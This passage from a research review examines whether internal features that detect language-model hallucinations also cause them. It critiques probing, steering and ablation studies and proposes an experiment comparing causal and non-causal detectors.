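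Later layers can also restore a signal that researchers remove. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which a direction in the hidden states identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy. Removing the direction did not prevent hallucinations, and the signal reappeared in later layers within two or three steps. The model may have rebuilt a cause of the error from other information, or the error may have had an unrelated cause and produced the signal again. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

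### Detection without control

*Readable but Not Controllable* tests detection and control on the same medical questions. The researchers ran three medical models and one general model on about 21,000 questions from four datasets, then trained linear classifiers on the neurons of one layer. The table's first two columns of AUROCs are for selected neurons and for 500 random ones, with all the datasets combined. The third, calculated here from the counts in the paper, is for a rule that ranks each answer only by its dataset's hallucination rate, similar to the task rule for RAGTruth. The last is for a classifier trained and tested only on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

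| Model | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Dataset rule | MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 | 0.785 |

Random neurons may do so well for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA because the classifiers mostly detect which dataset a question comes from. Meditron hallucinated on 74% of the MedQA questions but on only 5% of those in another dataset, and almost any set of a few hundred neurons probably contains enough information to tell the two datasets apart. The Llama classifier is more convincing because it also works on MedQA questions alone.

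To test whether the selected neurons control hallucination, the researchers changed those in one layer while the models answered questions held out from training. They also steered the models along the main direction of variation in the neurons' activity and along the difference between the average states for hallucinated and correct answers. Changing the selected neurons moved the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger interventions did not make correct answers more likely. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls after correction for multiple tests, though some had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

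This failure is unsurprising for classifiers that mostly recognise the dataset, because altering the signs that a question comes from an exam doesn't help the model answer it. The result for Llama is better evidence that features can detect hallucinations without controlling them, but it covers only changes to a single layer. The random neurons are also an imperfect comparison, because they detected hallucinations almost as well as the selected ones.

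Roy and colleagues had even less success when they tried to correct wrong answers to TriviaQA questions in seven models with 117 million to seven billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They added this difference at one layer, just before the model wrote its first word, at six strengths, some positive and some negative. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

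A correction rate of exactly zero is surprising, because Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 of the 500 questions wrong and a strong intervention would be expected to correct at least a few by accident. The rate also stayed at zero when the model sampled words according to their probabilities, although resampling alone sometimes fixes an error. A positive control, such as steering the model to answer in another language, would show whether the intervention affected the output at all.

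The directions may also have been poor, since the probes' AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.73. Steering also cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so most of its errors probably concerned facts it did not know. Roy and colleagues did not test steering at several positions or layers at once, and they limit their negative claim accordingly.

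*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* includes a positive control. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B always wrapped JSON, a data format, in formatting marks. One direction detected this formatting and, when added to the hidden state, removed it every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect. A probe also separated invented entities perfectly from real ones, but steering along the difference between the two groups' average states made the model invent more answers.

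Steering partly worked with another direction, built from opening words such as "Unfortunately". This direction detected invented entities almost perfectly, and steering with it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Tilting this direction slightly towards refusal also helped on harder questions, about plausible-sounding inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Refusals rose from 13% to 60%, with only one new error on 55 questions about real things. Refusing is the right response to a question about an invented treaty, but the experiment does not show that steering can correct a false answer about a real treaty.

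The paper also reports that the directions for detection and refusal are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and treats this consistency as a basic property of language models. A simpler possible explanation is that the directions were built from overlapping word lists. "I" and "The" have the same role in both directions, while "It" has opposite roles. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, these three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

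There is wider evidence that the features most useful for detecting a behaviour may be the wrong ones to intervene on. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), give each sparse-autoencoder feature two scores. The input score measures how well the words associated with a feature match the text that activates it. The output score measures how well those words match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering.

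### Features that change the answers

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the parts of a truth probe that affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and used a probe that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They split the hidden state into 16,384 features with an autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in each feature changed the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

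They then ablated features and counted how many answers changed. Ablating 16 of the features shared by the two rankings changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The next table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features in each set. The last column shows how far the ablation moved the probe's score.

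| Features ablated | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the probe, weighted by activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best match to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

This is good evidence that some features the probe uses also affect the answer. The size of the disturbance does not explain the result, because the features that best matched the probe's weights made up 13.9% of the hidden state's length and the shared features only 5.7%. The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction influences behaviour, but the attempt to identify the influential features from the probe's weights alone failed.

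However, the ablation reduced the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0% in a test with 800 statements. It changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". These figures imply that about 74 of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one and about 16 did the reverse. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. The model had also been instructed to deceive, so its false answers were not ordinary hallucinations.

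In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the full standard. They studied questions that contradict a picture, for example by asking about an object that isn't in it. For each picture, they ran the model on a misleading question and a neutral one. They measured its preference for the hallucinated answer over the factual one with the same log ratio that Yu and colleagues used for recall errors.

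They then copied one attention head's output from the neutral run into the misleading one. If this lowers the log ratio from 1.2 to 0.9, the head's original output contributed 0.3 to the preference for the hallucination. Heads with a positive average contribution over 256 examples are "driving" heads, and those with a negative average are "resisting" heads.

On 500 new examples, switching off driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in all five models, and switching off resisting heads raised it. Switching off the same number of random heads left the rate close to normal. The heads identified using questions about missing objects also affected answers to questions that misdescribed an object or its relation to another. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, switching off the driving heads cut the error rate on attribute questions from 65% to 33%.

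Jiang and colleagues turned this into a correction method, MACI, which switches off the driving heads only when a classifier detects a conflict between question and picture. The table gives percentages for questions about missing objects, except for accuracy, which was measured on the neutral questions.

| Model | Hallucination, unaltered | Driving heads off | MACI | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, MACI |
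|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

The driving heads clearly contribute to these errors, but the corrected answers may not be good. An answer counts as hallucinated if it follows the false premise, so a model can improve its score by making a different mistake. MACI did not raise an AI judge's rating of answer quality for any model, and InternVL3's rating fell from 2.67 to 2.47 out of 4.

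MACI's classifier uses the outputs of the resisting heads and has an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The AUROC measures how well the classifier recognises misleading questions, which is easier than predicting whether the model will accept the false premise. The driving heads would have worked about as well for detection, but the classifier is meant to switch them off, so using their outputs would have mixed detection with the intervention.

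The largest correction comes from *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), which had Qwen2.5-7B operate live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the model chose an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box the page did not have. A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction as the model began to name a page element fixed 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. At those rates, the number of invalid actions per 1,000 would fall from 326 to about 96.

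This shows that a probe direction can strongly influence hallucination. It does not show that the agent completed more tasks, because a valid action may not be useful. The effect also dropped sharply when the researchers changed the format of the action list from JSON to a numbered list. Nor did they identify which components produce the errors, since adjusting attention heads and feed-forward blocks fixed at most 8.9% of them.

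### Recovering facts and changing course

For closed-book questions, the best evidence of an effect on whether answers are true comes from *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026), which fine-tuned three models on question-answer pairs, varying the share of facts each model had not known before. Training on unknown facts made the models worse at recalling facts they had known. Llama-3.1-8B answered 33.3% of test questions correctly after training on known facts, but 17.8% after training on unknown ones.

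The researchers looked for autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased, then steered the damaged model with one feature at a time. The best feature raised Llama's accuracy to 23.8%, recovering about 39% of the lost accuracy. The best features recovered a similar share in Mistral-7B and about 21% in Gemma-2-9B. The gains were nearly as large on questions not used to choose the features. Steering with control features that showed no trend mostly lowered accuracy. For the features they examined in detail, 72% to 87% of the newly correct answers were ones the model trained on known facts also got right.

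This shows that changing a feature can correct false answers, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the errors. Llama's best feature had become less active with training on unknown facts, and the researchers improved the answers by lowering it further rather than restoring it. The most effective settings generally pushed features well past their values in the undamaged model. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that these directions are the mechanism of forgetting. They also did not test whether the features can detect individual false answers.

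How much a feature's activity changed was a poor guide to its effect. Most features that changed greatly but failed the trend test did not improve accuracy, and a search based on size of change would have missed five of the twelve best features. This agrees with Tiwari and colleagues' finding that researchers need to intervene to learn which features matter.

Akarlar's main experiment compares right and wrong answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times. It produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions on 27 of them. For instance, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, it sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon", a former capital. Akarlar then copied a hidden state from one kind of run into the other, just after the two had diverged.

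Copying the model's state from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Copying in the other direction produced a correct answer in at most 33.3% of trials, compared with 12.5% when the correct state came from a different prompt. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

There are two reasons to doubt the size of this asymmetry. First, the 33.3% is the best of 28 layers with 24 trials each, and the average was 16.0%. If every layer had a true rate of 16% and the trials were independent, the best layer would reach 33.3% by chance more than half the time. Second, the controls cover only the attempts at correction. Resampling the prompts alone gave a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so some of the "corrupted" runs may have been wrong anyway.

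### Whether a detector needs a cause

A detector that only flags doubtful answers can use any signal that accompanies errors in the conditions where people use it, even if the signal does not reflect their cause. Such a signal can also help reduce errors. Lookback Lens improved summaries through guided decoding, which chose among the model's own candidates without changing anything inside the model. The classifier for Meditron could be useful to a service that receives the same mix of exam and research questions as the test, even if it mostly recognises which dataset a question came from.

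A cause can also be a worse detector than one of its effects. Closed-book errors may come from a missing fact, a misleading association or a distracting prompt. A detector that measures only one of these causes will miss errors from the others. A late hidden state or the output probabilities may respond to all three. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the direction that controlled refusals separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

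The case for using causal features is strongest when conditions change. If the service starts to receive only exam questions, Meditron's classifier loses most of its value, because its accuracy depended on the mix of datasets. A causal feature should hold up better, but only while its mechanism still operates. Aghzal and colleagues found a direction that influenced the agent's actions, but a new list format weakened both detection and steering.

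Causes also matter for repair, because changing a by-product of an error doesn't fix the error. But the detector and the repair can use different features. MACI, for example, detects a conflict with one set of attention heads and switches off a different set. A system can also respond to a warning without knowing the cause, by searching for a source, sampling a new answer or declining to answer.

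### An experiment to decide it

None of these studies tests whether causal features make more reliable detectors. A direct test would compare features that detect errors equally well but differ in their effect on the answers.

Researchers could start with questions that one open model answers correctly only some of the time, as Akarlar did, and compare only answers to the same question. They would use half of the questions to measure how well each autoencoder feature separates right answers from wrong ones. They would then ablate the features on the other half and measure the change in the model's preference for the true answer. They would need to ablate closely correlated features together, so that redundancy does not hide an effect, and compare each group with random features of similar size and activity.

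Researchers could then build two detectors with the same number of features and the same AUROC on new questions of the original kind. One would use features whose ablation makes true answers more likely, and the other features whose ablation has no more effect than the random control. A plain probe and output confidence would serve as baselines.

The decisive step would be to change the conditions without retraining, for example with a new prompt format, a different task and a fine-tuned version of the model. With about 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers in each test, the researchers would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference in AUROC if the answers were independent. Several answers to the same question are not fully independent, so each test would need to be somewhat larger.

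If the detector with causal features kept more of its accuracy, that would support choosing signals for their causal role. A similar loss in both detectors would mean that causal influence doesn't explain why a detector transfers. Researchers could also intervene on the causal features and count how many wrong answers became right, how many right answers became wrong and how many became refusals. They would also need to measure any loss of accuracy on unrelated tasks. The features might do well on this test even if they transferred no better, and they would then be useful for correcting hallucinations but no better than other features for detecting them.
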